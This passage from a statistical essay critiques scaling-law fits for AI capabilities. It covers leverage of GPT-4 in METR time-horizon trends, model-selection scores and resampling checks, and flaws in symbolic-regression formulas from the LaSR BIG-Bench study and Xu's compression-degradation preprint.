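where e is the ordinary miss with the point included and h is the point's leverage. Leverage measures how far the fitted curve follows a point. If h = 0.9 and the point moves up by 1, the curve at that place moves up by 0.9. For a straight line,

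h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the x values. The y values do not appear, so a researcher can calculate leverage before measuring anything. GPT-4 came out 690 days before the average date of the six, and the sum of squares is 616,790, so its leverage is 1/6 + 690²/616,790, or about 0.94. The table gives all six, with misses in doublings. A positive miss means that the model did better than the line.

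| Model | Leverage | Miss when included | Miss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | +0.11 | +1.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.56 |
| o3 | 0.18 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.19 | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | +0.16 | +0.22 |

GPT-4 has the smallest error of the six models when the fit includes it, but by far the largest when it is left out. The line fitted to the other five models predicts a horizon of 1.1 minutes for GPT-4, less than a third of the actual value. GPT-4 seemed to fit well because including it pulled the line close to its value.

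Leverages always add up to the number of constants, which is two for a line, so GPT-4 accounts for nearly half of the total. Tipton also calculates how much such unevenness increases prediction error. In the six-model line, uncertainty in the constants adds about 5.6 times as much to the squared error of held-out predictions as it would if all six models had equal leverage. Taking logarithms of a skewed variable often makes leverages more even. For x values of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the largest has a leverage of 0.80 in a straight line fitted on the raw values and 0.42 in one fitted on their logarithms. Logarithms don't help with a gap of almost two years in the release dates.

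The doubling time therefore depends heavily on one measurement, GPT-4's horizon. If that horizon moves from one end of METR's interval to the other while everything else stays fixed, the doubling time moves from 128 days to 183. GPT-4's horizon also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human completion time is a weak guide to how hard tasks are for AI systems, and that jumps in the horizon need a different interpretation from jumps elsewhere.

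Dropping GPT-4 doesn't solve the problem. The other five models span only 273 days, and the usual 95% interval for their doubling time is 76 to 257 days, which includes the 152-day estimate from the full set.

Removing an end point turns leave-one-out into a test of extrapolation. *Thermodynamics and dynamics of non-compact prismatic dislocation loops* (2026), a materials study, fitted closed-form functions to eight points. For two of its three functions, the large leave-one-out errors came mainly from the ends of the range, and the refitted functions generally predicted the interior points well. Averaging over all the points hides this difference. In the six-model line, GPT-4 contributes 81% of the total squared error under leave-one-out, so the average mostly reflects the error on GPT-4.

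*Think Fast* (2026) reports a leave-one-out check on a similar trend, for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The doubling time is 373 days with all models included (interval 167 to 691) and substantially longer without GPT-3.5. The paper still describes the trend as robust, because the error bars widen enough to contain the original estimate. This is a weak kind of robustness, since if removing one model greatly widens the interval, much of the evidence for the trend came from that model.

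The quadratic does far worse than the line. GPT-4's leverage in the quadratic fit is 0.9994, so the curve would pass almost exactly through GPT-4 whatever horizon GPT-4 had. Without GPT-4, the quadratic bends downwards instead of upwards, and its forecast for November 2026 drops from 69 hours to 4.3 hours, which is less than Opus 4.5 had already achieved.

The leave-one-out shortcut is exact only for formulas that are linear in their constants, such as a power law on logarithmic axes. The Chinchilla form does not qualify because of its exponents and the added constant E, so a researcher has to refit it each time a point is removed. In symbolic regression, refitting the constants is not enough. If someone runs PySR on 20 points and then refits only the constants of the selected skeleton with each point removed, the search has already used every removed point to choose that skeleton. A valid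 test repeats the whole search 20 times, each time without the point it will later predict.

Those 20 searches may well return several different formulas, in which case the score measures the search procedure rather than the published formula. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, makes the general point for classifiers that sort cases into two groups. Cross-validation estimates the average error of the refitted classifiers, which people usually assume is close enough to the final classifier's error. In Huang's simulations with 100 cases in each group, this assumption failed for the error rates of the separate groups. Ten-fold cross-validation, which removes a tenth of the data at a time, tracked those rates less accurately than the plain error on the training data did. Huang studied a particular type of classifier, but a symbolic search has more room to change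 its answer between refits than a classifier with one threshold.

### Splits by family and by date

Leave-one-out doesn't protect against related data, because a point's relatives stay in the fit. The remedy is to remove each family of related points as a whole. METR (2026) did this in a March post on modelling choices, using its suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families. It predicted each family from a curve fitted to the others. The standard method fits two constants per AI model, a horizon and a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A version with a single slope for all models predicted the removed families better than any alternative METR tried, on both of its error measures, so the separate slopes evidently added more noise than information.

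When the rows are AI models, the equivalent is to remove every model from one developer or one family. Three of the six models above come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The Anthropic models alone give a doubling time of 113 days, and the OpenAI models give 148 days. Each line is fitted to only three points, so the gap may be due to chance. Splitting by developer gives only two groups, which suggests that the six rows contain little independent evidence.

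Extrapolation tests split the data by scale or date. Bryant and Liu hold out the tenth of runs that used the most compute, or the runs with the largest training sets, and keep all runs with the same value on the same side of the split. This is close to how scaling laws are used in practice, but it leaves few points for scoring. On their smallest grid the test set has only four runs, so they draw no conclusions from narrow margins there.

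Testing a formula on data it wasn't fitted to can reverse a conclusion based on fit alone. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) tracks growth over 500 rounds in toy systems that discover equations. A curve that levels off described the full record better than a power law, according to AIC, a standard score that balances fit against the number of constants. But when the paper fitted both forms to the first 100 rounds and predicted the other 400, the power law was more accurate on every run. In one case its error was 129.6, compared with 484.1 for the curve that levels off.

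This does not prove that growth will never level off. According to the paper, the power law did best because growth had not yet levelled off in the rounds it had to predict. An extrapolation test can evaluate formulas only over the range of the available data.

The six-model forecasts have the same problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. For that date, the line through all six models predicts 6.7 hours, the line without GPT-4 predicts 8.9 hours, and the quadratic predicts 9.2 hours. All three are too low, and the quadratic is closest.

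These results do not show that growth is faster than exponential. The six horizons date from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so they are not directly comparable with the horizon of Opus 4.6. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so under the January method Opus 4.6 might have had a horizon of up to 15 hours, and all three predictions would have missed by more. METR also found that the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 publicly available tasks. On that figure, the line through all six models comes closest and the quadratic overshoots, so which formula comes closest depends on a few dozen tasks.

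METR estimates that its choice of tasks often makes a measured horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and all three predictions fall within a factor of two of the measured value. In a January note on the metric's limits, one of the main authors at METR (2026) wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Later measurements would separate the formulas better, since their forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4 for February 2026 but 2.7 for November. But METR's suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not confirm a horizon of 50 or 69 hours.

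### AICc and description length

Instead of removing data, a researcher can penalise formulas for their constants. AICc is a version of AIC for small samples. For least-squares fits it is

AICc = n·ln(error) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

where error is the mean squared error and K is the number of constants plus one, for the unknown size of the noise. Lower is better. AIC consists of the first two terms, and the last is the correction for small samples. For the line through all six models K is 3, and for the quadratic it is 4.

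| Score | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −9.3 | −9.8 |
| BIC | −10.0 | −10.7 |
| AICc | 2.7 | 30.1 |

The quadratic has a slightly better AIC but a much worse AICc, because the AICc correction rises from 12 to 40. Six points cannot support a formula with four constants, since the correction would then require dividing by zero.

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of ln n for each constant, where n is the number of data points, while AIC adds 2. BIC is therefore stricter than AIC only with eight or more points. With six points, ln n is 1.79, so BIC is more lenient. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) explain in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that BIC approximates a formula's average fit over all values of its constants. A formula with many constants may fit well at the best values but badly at most others. They argue that BIC is incomplete without a prior for the skeleton.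 Complex formulas vastly outnumber simple ones, so treating all skeletons as equally likely in effect assumes that the right one is probably complex.

Description length includes that prior. It is half the BIC minus the logarithm of the formula's prior probability, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. With the earlier code of 2.8 bits per node, the quadratic needs 11.2 bits for its four extra nodes and 1.3 bits for its extra constant, but its better fit saves 1.8 bits. The line's description is therefore 10.7 bits shorter, almost entirely because its skeleton takes fewer bits to encode.

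That penalty also roughly accounts for the search, since a long formula is one of a great many that the program could have tried. AICc doesn't account for the search, so it gives a two-constant formula the same penalty whether a person wrote it down in advance or a program picked it from a million candidates.

Both scores also treat every row as independent. In the earlier example, 11,000 correlated benchmark scores carried about as much information as 109 independent ones. Using n = 11,000 there overstates the evidence for any improvement in fit about a hundredfold, so a gain of a tenth of a bit looks like ten bits. A researcher can correct for this by using the effective sample size, if a decent estimate of the correlation is available.

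### Controls with nothing to find

A direct way to test a formula search is to give it data without any pattern. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated points that were always 31 plus random noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. The right answer is the constant 31. PySR with default settings never returned it and always chose a much more complex formula, even with low noise and many points. Their Bayesian program returned a constant every time.

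The failure happens because PySR's selection rule favors formulas that improve on the next simpler one. A constant has no simpler formula to improve on, so PySR returns some relationship whether or not one exists. In another experiment, the true formula was a straight line, which PySR found when noise was low but overfitted badly when noise was high.

For real data, the usual control is to shuffle the benchmark scores randomly among the models, rerun the whole search, record the best fit, and repeat this many times. If the real data do not give a clearly better fit than the shuffled data, the fit is not evidence of a real regularity. Because every shuffle repeats the search, this control accounts for the number of skeletons tried, which AICc does not. If the models come in families, the researcher has to shuffle whole families. Otherwise the shuffled data will have less structure than the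 real data, and the real fit will look better by comparison than it should.

Shuffling the target is a weak test for scaling data, though, because later and larger models are already known to score better, and almost any rising curve will pass. A more useful control is to assume the simple law is true, generate artificial data from the fitted power law plus noise, run the search on them, and count how often a more elaborate formula improves the fit by at least as much as it did on the real data. For a quadratic fitted to the six models, the standard F-test gives this frequency without simulation. If the straight line were true, a quadratic would improve the fit by at least as much as it does here about 30% of the time.

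### Bootstrap and conformal intervals

A bootstrap draws n rows at random from the n available, with repeats allowed, and refits the formula. Doing this hundreds of times shows how much the result varies. With six models, about a third of the draws leave out GPT-4. Those refits cluster around a different doubling time from the rest, and a single interval around both groups doesn't show that the difference comes from one model. The rows in a draw should also be independent units. For each model's horizon, METR draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts.

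A formula can predict badly even when the bootstrap intervals on its constants are very narrow. In *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, 500 refits of the saturating curve gave 95% intervals no wider than 0.015 on one constant and 0.0001 on the other, for four of the five runs. Yet in the forecasting test, that curve predicted worse than the power law on every run. Every refit uses the same functional form, so the width of the intervals shows how precisely the data determine the constants if that form is right.

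Bryant and Liu refit each formula on 200 bootstrap draws and report how often one formula beats another on the held-out runs. This win rate is a sensible summary, and a better guide than the p-value they compute from the count of wins by treating the 200 draws as separate experiments. A formula that wins 124 times out of 200 has p < 0.001 under their test. With 2,000 draws and the same 62% win rate, the p-value would be vastly smaller, although nobody would have collected more data.

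They recognise that a bootstrap understates the uncertainty of a prediction, because it leaves out the noise in the new observation and any systematic error in the formula. They therefore use conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the errors that a formula has actually made. They sort the runs along the axis they want to extrapolate, fit the formula to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on all the runs above. Then they move the cut up by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. To get the ends of a 90% interval for a new run, they adjust the predicted loss by one of the largest errors in each direction.

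Conformal prediction needs at least 19 errors to give a 90% interval with 5% in each tail, and with six errors the best possible coverage is 71%. Moving the cut produces more errors but no new data. A grid of 100 runs yields 375 errors from only 60 different runs, and errors for the same run are closely related. The method also assumes that the new case resembles the calibration cases. This may hold for a run slightly larger than the biggest in the grid, but it does not hold for one 100 times larger, so the interval there has no guarantee.

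### When noise hides the true formula

Even a perfect search with a perfect selection rule can fail if the data are too noisy. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas with increasing amounts of noise and ranked candidate formulas by description length in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*. When noise was low, the true formula always ranked first. When noise was high, a simpler formula had a shorter description, and no method could identify the true one from the data alone. For one test formula with 100 data points, the ranking began to fail at a noise level of about 0.6 and failed on almost every dataset above 2.

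They also derived an estimate of where this happens. The true formula loses once its better fit no longer pays for its extra length compared with a constant. In bits, their condition becomes

s = d/√(2^(2C/n) − 1)

where s is the critical noise level, d is the typical gap between the true formula and the constant over the observed range, C is the extra description length of the true formula and n is the number of points. This is an upper limit, because some third formula may beat the true one at lower noise. More data raise s, and with unlimited data the true formula wins at any fixed noise level.

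For scaling laws, the serious alternative is usually a plain power law, not a constant, and the same reasoning applies with a much smaller d. Suppose the true law is a power law plus an offset, such as an irreducible loss, and the best plain power law is typically within 5% of it over the observed range. The offset adds two nodes and a constant to the formula. Under the same code, the offset is detectable only if the noise is below the following levels.

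| Number of points | Highest noise at which the offset is detectable |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 5.9% |
| 80 | 12% |

With 10% noise, it takes about 53 independent points. Loss measurements from a controlled grid can meet this requirement, but a series of one or two dozen frontier models with horizons uncertain by a factor of two cannot.

Near the limit, several quite different formulas often have almost the same description length. Statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo think this is normal with real data, and they recommend averaging the predictions of many formulas, weighted by their probability, instead of trusting the single best one.

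Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also find that when the noise is far above the limit, the simple formula predicts new data about as well as the true one could, because the noise is much larger than the difference between them. But they drew the new data from the same range as the old, so forecasters should treat this result with care. Outside that range, the difference can grow while the noise stays the same, as it did with the offset in the eight-point example.

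## What has symbolic regression found in AI benchmark data?

Two studies have used symbolic regression to find formulas for language models' benchmark scores. One had 53,812 rows of data, and the other had between 16 and 60 rows for each formula. Both produced short formulas with encouraging test results, but calculations from the published numbers show that the formulas are worth much less than those results suggest.

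### How LaSR uses a language model

*Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaSR, a program that adds a language model to PySR. Cranmer, who wrote PySR, is a co-author. PySR's mutations change a formula a little at a time, so each population tends to settle on variations of one formula. On the project's page, *LaSR*, the team compare these clusters to islands. They hoped a language model could jump to formulas that look quite different but express a related idea.

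LaSR runs PySR's usual search but uses the language model for about 1% of the steps that create new formulas. The model receives the variable names, the permitted operators, one or two existing formulas and a few "concepts", which are English statements about what good formulas have in common. It returns new formulas, which compete with the rest on how well they fit.

The concepts also come from the language model. After each round of evolution, LaSR takes the formulas on the Pareto front and some of the worst ones, and prompts the model to describe what separates the two groups. During a search for the electric field of a dipole, an early concept was that sine functions in the good formulas pointed to waves or other periodic phenomena. The model then merges older concepts into new ones. Concept quality is hard to measure, so LaSR keeps every concept.

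The prompt for the merging step asks for ideas "unique and interesting enough to amaze the world's best mathematicians", although the search is for short formulas. One sample reply to another prompt includes θ^log(θ/θ), which always equals 1. Such suggestions do little harm, because the search soon discards formulas that fit badly. The concepts could do more harm. The team warns that some may reflect the language model's training data and mislead the scientists who read them.

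On 100 physics equations with a little added noise, LaSR found the exact formula for 72, compared with 59 for plain PySR and 40 for the next best program. In a second table, 72 is the cumulative total of four LaSR settings, each run only on the equations that earlier settings had missed. The first setting alone solved 67, though the paper's introduction gives 66. LaSR still outperformed PySR, which solved only three more equations when allowed to run for up to ten hours on each.

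To check that the language model was not just recalling famous formulas, Grayeli and colleagues also generated 41 unfamiliar ones. LaSR's formulas explained 91% of the variation in the test data and PySR's explained 7%. But the team chose those 41 by running PySR on random equations and keeping the ones it fitted badly, so PySR was almost certain to do poorly. Neither program recovered any of the true formulas.

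LaSR used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are now far behind current models. Later work, such as Xie and colleagues' LLM-PySR, also uses the language model differently.

### A scaling law for BIG-Bench

Grayeli and colleagues then used LaSR to look for a new scaling law. Their data came from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks in subjects from linguistics to physics, with scores from 55 language models. They kept the tasks with multiple-choice scoring, which left 53,812 rows. Each row has a score between 0 and 1, some properties of the model, and the number of worked examples in the prompt (shots).

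The search ran overnight for seven hours, with 3,840 populations of 200 formulas each. That is 768,000 formulas at any one time, about 14 for every row of data. Grayeli and colleagues also steered the search towards formulas in which scores rise with more training. The formula they report is

score = 0.360 − 0.0248/(steps/116,051)^shots

where steps is the number of training steps, or how many times training updated the model's parameters. To compare it with the alternatives, they fitted each formula's constants to 43,049 rows and measured the mean squared error on the other 10,763.

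| Formula | Free parameters | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| LaSR's formula | 3 | 0.03655 ± 0.00281 |
| Chinchilla form | 5 | 0.03664 ± 0.00283 |
| Chinchilla form with shots added | 5 | 0.03655 ± 0.00280 |
| A constant | 1 | 0.09324 ± 0.01992 |

The Chinchilla form here predicts the score instead of the loss, using model size and the number of training steps multiplied by batch size (the amount of data in each step). Another version also multiplies the exponent of the training term by the number of shots, an idea taken from LaSR's formula.

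Grayeli and colleagues conclude that their formula does as well as Chinchilla with two fewer constants. The two squared errors differ by only 0.00009, about a thirtieth of the stated uncertainty, so the formulas are effectively tied. Neither predicts well, though, since a squared error of 0.0366 means that predictions typically miss by about 19 percentage points.

### What the formula predicts

This table gives the formula's predictions, in per cent, for models trained for 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times 116,051 steps.

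| Training steps | 0 shots | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,013 | 33.5 | 26.1 | −3.7 | −122.9 |
| 58,026 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
| 116,051 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| 232,102 | 33.5 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| 464,204 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.0 |

With no examples in the prompt, the exponent is zero, so the formula predicts 33.5% for every model, no matter how many steps it trained for. The modified Chinchilla form has a similar defect, since its training term also becomes a constant without examples.

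For models trained for more than 116,051 steps, the formula is nearly constant, with all predictions between 33.5% and 36.0%. Below that point, extra examples lower the predicted score at an increasing rate. With three shots, the formula predicts a negative score for any model trained for fewer than about 47,600 steps.

Grayeli and colleagues describe the formula as doing the opposite, writing that more shots exponentially improve the performance of "low-resource models", with smaller gains for models that trained longer. Changing the minus sign to a plus would produce that pattern, because a model trained for 58,026 steps would then rise from 38.5% with no shots to 55.9% with three. But a model trained for 232,102 steps would score only 36.3% with three shots, so longer training would make models worse. Neither sign gives both expected effects, because scores rise with training only if the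 term is negative, and examples help weakly trained models only if it is positive.

They also mention a flaw, which is that the trend reverses when the number of shots is odd, though they write that most of the data have an even number. In the appendix, they swap odd and even in both claims. Neither version follows from the printed constants, because steps divided by 116,051 is positive, and a positive number raised to any power stays positive. A reversal would require a negative constant in place of 116,051, so the remark may describe a different fit from the one in the paper.

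Model size does not appear in the formula, so a model with 10 million parameters and one with 100 billion get the same prediction if they trained for the same number of steps. The number of steps is also a poor measure of training without the batch size, because a step with twice the batch uses twice the data. A formula that ignores size is unlikely to generalise to other kinds of models, though Grayeli and colleagues suggest that having fewer constants might help it do so.

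### An implausible baseline

The only evidence that the formula has learned anything about BIG-Bench is that its error is 0.037, compared with 0.093 for a constant, and that gap is too large to be right.

When a formula of this type is fitted by least squares, its advantage in mean squared error over the best constant equals the variance of its predictions. The advantage here is 0.0932 − 0.0366, or about 0.057, so the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. But the formula never predicts a score above 36%. If its predictions also never go below zero, their standard deviation can't exceed 18 points, which would require half of them to be 0% and half 36%. For models trained beyond 116,051 steps, the limit is 1.3 points. The printed formula could therefore have the printed advantage only by predicting negative scores for many rows, and those predictions would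 be badly wrong.

The constant was probably fitted badly. The best constant is the average of the training scores, and if its true error is close to 0.037, the constant in the comparison was about 24 points away from that average. The rest of the paper contains two signs of a bad fit. The uncertainty on the constant's error is seven times as large as on the others, although the average of 43,049 scores should hardly vary. Also, the first three formulas on LaSR's Pareto front are A, A − B and A − C/A, which are all constants. A − B could only have joined A on the front if the search had failed to find the best value of A.

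Another possible explanation is that each letter represents many numbers, such as one per task. A − B could then be more flexible than A, and the comparison table would undercount the free parameters. Grayeli and colleagues mention that the BIG-Bench run involved fitting "a matrix of parameters" instead of single numbers, but they print the final formula with three ordinary numbers, which makes this explanation less likely.

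Grayeli and colleagues call the constant's performance "acceptable". That is a strange description of an error two and a half times as large as the others, but a fair one if the constant's true error is about 0.037. In that case, LaSR's formula, both versions of Chinchilla and the constant all do about equally well, and none of the first three captures much of a scaling law.

One possible reason they all fail in the same way is that BIG-Bench scores depend heavily on the task, and none of these formulas contains information about the task. Suppose half the tasks offered two answers, half offered four, and every model guessed. Scores would average 50% on the first half and 25% on the second, and that difference alone would produce a variance of 0.0156, more than two fifths of the formula's error. A table of average scores by task would probably beat all four formulas without using any information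 about the models.

### Rows, models and cosines

Grayeli and colleagues do not say whether they split the data by row or by model, but the row counts strongly suggest a split by row. The 43,049 training rows are within one row of 80% of the 53,812 total. A split by model would be very unlikely to come so close, because the rows don't divide evenly among the 55 models.

This makes the test much easier because none of the models in it is new. Each of the 55 models has nearly a thousand rows on average, so a random fifth of the rows will almost certainly include some from every model. A fair test would hold out all the rows of, say, 11 models and compare the formula with the average score for each task. Even then, the formula's only inputs are steps and shots. If the rows cover four different numbers of shots, the 55 models can have at most 220 combinations of the two, so the effective sample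 size is much closer to 220 than to 53,812.

Grayeli and colleagues describe the split only when they compare the finished formulas. The search may have used all the rows, in which case the held-out rows also helped choose the skeleton. They also don't report a run of plain PySR on the same data, so it is unclear whether the concept library contributed to the result.

The longer formulas on the Pareto front are overfitted. Every formula with a complexity of 13 or more contains the cosine of the number of training steps, and the longest also contain the cosine of the number of parameters. A cosine of training steps implies that performance rises and falls about every six steps, which is implausible. The cosine of a large number behaves almost like a random label. For example, it is −0.999 for 100,000 steps, −0.57 for 100,001 and +0.38 for 100,002. In a dataset of 55 models, this gives each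 different number of steps its own arbitrary value, which a formula can use to fit individual models.

LaSR could use cosine because all the experiments used the same published list of operators, which includes sine and cosine, and many of the physics equations need them. The preference for scores that rise with training did not exclude the formulas with cosines. Grayeli and colleagues sensibly reported the formula at complexity 10 instead. But the cosines show that the search was fitting the peculiarities of individual models, and the same search on the same data produced the shorter formulas.

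### Predicting the damage from compression

In the April preprint *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) used symbolic regression to look for a formula that predicts how much accuracy a language model loses when it is compressed. Compression makes a model cheaper to run but usually less accurate, and testing every possible setting takes many hours of computing.

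The study covers low-rank compression, which replaces each of the matrices (large tables of numbers) that make up most of a language model with two thin matrices whose product is close to the original. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. Two matrices of 4,096 by 512 contain 4.2 million, so this compression keeps a quarter of the parameters. Xu calls the share of parameters kept the compression ratio, γ, so a low γ means heavy compression. The standard technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), breaks a matrix into components, each with a strength called its singular value, and keeps the strongest ones (512 in this example).

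Some matrices are easier to compress than others. Xu measures the difference with the stable rank, ρ, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. A high stable rank means that a matrix is hard to compress. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 103/100, or 1.03, and its strongest component holds 97% of that sum. If the values are 5, 5, 5 and 5, the stable rank is 4 and the strongest component holds only 25%.

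Xu compressed models from two families, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion). The compression covered the attention layers (which move information between tokens), the MLP layers (which process each token separately), or both. Xu used plain SVD, two versions of ASVD, and SVD-LLM. ASVD rescales each matrix according to how strongly its inputs are active before compressing it, while SVD-LLM readjusts the result afterwards using sample data. The accuracy scores came from six multiple-choice benchmarks.

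Xu wrote 42 formula templates by hand, each with up to three predictors. A search with gplearn, the older evolutionary program, produced 20 more formulas within Xu's length limits. Xu scored each formula by the correlation between its leave-one-out predictions and the true values. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions plotted against the true values fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

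The table gives the highest correlation for accuracy in each group, with the number of rows in brackets.

| Method | Attention | MLP | Both layer types | All rows together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 0.465 (26) | 0.298 (18) | 0.718 (16) | 0.280 (60) |
| ASVD | 0.890 (16) | 0.839 (16) | 0.823 (16) | 0.773 (48) |
| ASVD, stable-rank version | 0.560 (16) | 0.542 (16) | 0.227 (16) | 0.441 (48) |
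| SVD-LLM | 0.536 (16) | 0.756 (16) | 0.286 (16) | 0.674 (48) |

Xu's main result is that γ·ρ, the compression ratio times the stable rank, has a correlation with accuracy loss of 0.890 for attention layers and 0.839 for MLP layers. Both figures come from ASVD, with 16 rows each, although the abstract connects them with all four compression methods. On attention layers, the other three methods have correlations between 0.465 and 0.560.

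The 0.280 for plain SVD comes from a different formula, γ² + e^(−γ), fitted to all 60 rows at once, so comparing it with 0.890 would be misleading. The comparable figure for ASVD is 0.773, which is still much better.

### Picking the best of many on 16 rows

The 0.890 and 0.839 figures are each the highest among at least 62 candidates. Xu also tried three versions of the target (relative loss, raw accuracy and log-odds) and four ways of averaging the stable rank over a model's matrices, keeping the one with the strongest correlations. The highest figure from a search like this is usually partly due to luck. With 16 independent rows, a measured correlation of 0.890 has a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.96. If ten formulas all had a true correlation of 0.76 and their errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.89. The formulas here share variables and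 data, which reduces the effect, but there are many more than ten of them.

Chance alone probably can't explain the result. If 62 unrelated formulas were each fitted to 16 rows, the best would typically reach an ordinary correlation of around 0.6, and less under leave-one-out. But some pattern was certain to exist, because removing more of a model damages it more. The important question is whether γ·ρ predicts the damage better than γ alone. Xu lists that comparison among the checks still to do, even though a straight line in γ is the first of the 42 templates.

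Leave-one-out also gives less protection here than it seems to. gplearn evolved its formulas on all the rows, and the leave-one-out step only refitted the slope and intercept. The 16 rows come from at most ten models, each compressed by different amounts, so when one row is left out, the fit often still includes other versions of the same model.

For plain SVD, the best formula on five of the six benchmarks uses only the logarithms of the stable rank and the model's original size, not the compression ratio. This looks like a serious problem. If the stable rank is that of the original weights, as it must be for predicting damage in advance, the formula gives the same answer whether compression keeps 90% of a model or 10%. Its correlations on these benchmarks (between 0.35 and 0.66) must then come from differences between models.

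In 13 of the 20 formulas from gplearn, the leave-one-out correlation is 0.80 times the ordinary correlation, to within rounding. For example, 0.590 becomes 0.472 and 0.485 becomes 0.388. In three others the ratio is 0.84. Refitting would normally reduce the correlations by uneven amounts, since different formulas depend on different rows. The pattern is hard to explain unless the leave-one-out figures come from a fixed multiplier, which Xu doesn't describe. This problem may not affect the figures of 0.890 and 0.839, which are not among these 20.

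It's also unclear where the winning formula came from. Xu attributes γ·ρ to symbolic regression, but it isn't among the 20 published discoveries or the 42 templates. The closest template uses effective rank, a related measure of how spread out the singular values are. The formula that won most often for plain SVD is also missing from both lists, so there were more than 62 candidates.

### Does the theory support γ·ρ?

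Xu argues that the winning formula makes sense because γ measures how aggressive the compression is and ρ measures how strongly a matrix resists it. But γ is the share of parameters kept, so a larger γ means gentler compression and should reduce the damage, while a larger ρ should increase it. Keeping half of a matrix with a stable rank of 10 and keeping a quarter of one with a stable rank of 20 both give γ·ρ = 5, so the formula predicts the same loss for both. The second case should do much more damage, because it removes more from a matrix that is harder to compress.

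The theory in the paper leads to a different formula. It starts from the correct inequality that if compression keeps k components, the share of the matrix that it loses is at least 1 − k/ρ. After averaging over matrices, Xu arrives at a lower limit proportional to 1 − γ/ρ and writes that this "recovers" the product γ·ρ, but the limit contains the ratio γ/ρ. The inequality is also uninformative unless ρ is larger than k. In the example above, k is 512, so for a matrix with a stable rank of 100, the inequality only requires the loss to be at least 1 − 5.12, which is negative, and any loss meets that requirement.

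Uncompressed models provide another check on the fitted formula, a + b·γ·ρ. At γ = 1 the loss of accuracy is zero by definition, but the formula gives a + b·ρ, which can be zero for every model only if they all have the same stable rank ρ. The formula may still be useful in the middle of the range, where it is a straight line in γ with a slope that depends on the model, but it isn't a law for the full range of compression.

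Xu also argues that attention layers are more predictable than MLP layers because of how errors pass through each type. The evidence is the gap between 0.890 for attention and 0.839 for MLP, which is about half its standard error with 16 rows in each group. For SVD-LLM the order is reversed, with 0.536 for attention and 0.756 for MLP.

To support the explanation, Xu compressed random matrices with the same dimensions as Qwen3's and fitted 17 curves to the resulting errors. For attention, a fourth-degree polynomial ranked first with a correlation of 0.9996, but a straight line reached 0.9953. Correlation barely distinguishes these curves. The top five all have four or five constants.

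In the same experiment, attention layers had a smaller error than MLP layers at every compression level in the table. With about half the parameters kept, the error was 0.39 for attention and 0.78 for MLP layers. Xu nevertheless concludes that attention is more sensitive, because its error grows 13-fold as the share of parameters kept falls from 87% to 10%, while the MLP error grows only threefold. The attention error grows by a larger factor only because it starts lower, and a developer choosing which layers to compress should care about the error itself.

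### When loss and accuracy come apart

Xu also tried to predict perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a standard set of Wikipedia text. This was harder than predicting benchmark scores, although loss is usually much easier to predict in scaling laws. When Xu pooled the three layer groups for each method, the best correlation for any method was 0.093, which is too weak to be useful. The highest correlation for an individual layer type was 0.736, but that is again the best of many tries on 16 rows.

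Perplexity and accuracy were also only loosely related across the compressed models. Their correlation was 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and 0.75 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. It was only 0.45 on WinoGrande and 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Xu has a reasonable explanation. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the model's answer is the ending whose whole token sequence it assigns the highest probability, so a better predictor of text tends to score better. On BoolQ, only one token counts. On WinoGrande, the designers removed questions that a model could answer from surface patterns in the wording. Compression can also make every answer less probable without changing their order, which raises perplexity but leaves accuracy unchanged. So a formula that predicts loss well, after compression or after training, may predict accuracy on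 one benchmark but not on another.

The symbolic regression contributed little to Xu's results, which cover 28 combinations of seven measures (the six benchmarks and perplexity) and four compression methods. Xu labels the best formula as a discovery of the search in only six combinations, and as a hand-written template in the other 22. Two of the six discovered formulas use only the average number of bits per parameter, and their leave-one-out correlations are 0.010 and −0.269. The other four are all γ·ρ.

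Xu acknowledges most of the missing checks, including confidence intervals for the correlations and a test across model families. The cross-family test would be the most informative, and the data for it already exist. It would involve fitting the formula to the Qwen3 models alone, predicting the loss of accuracy in the Gemma 3 models, then doing the reverse, and comparing the predictions with those from a straight line in γ.

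## Do richer hand-written formulas predict better than the power law?

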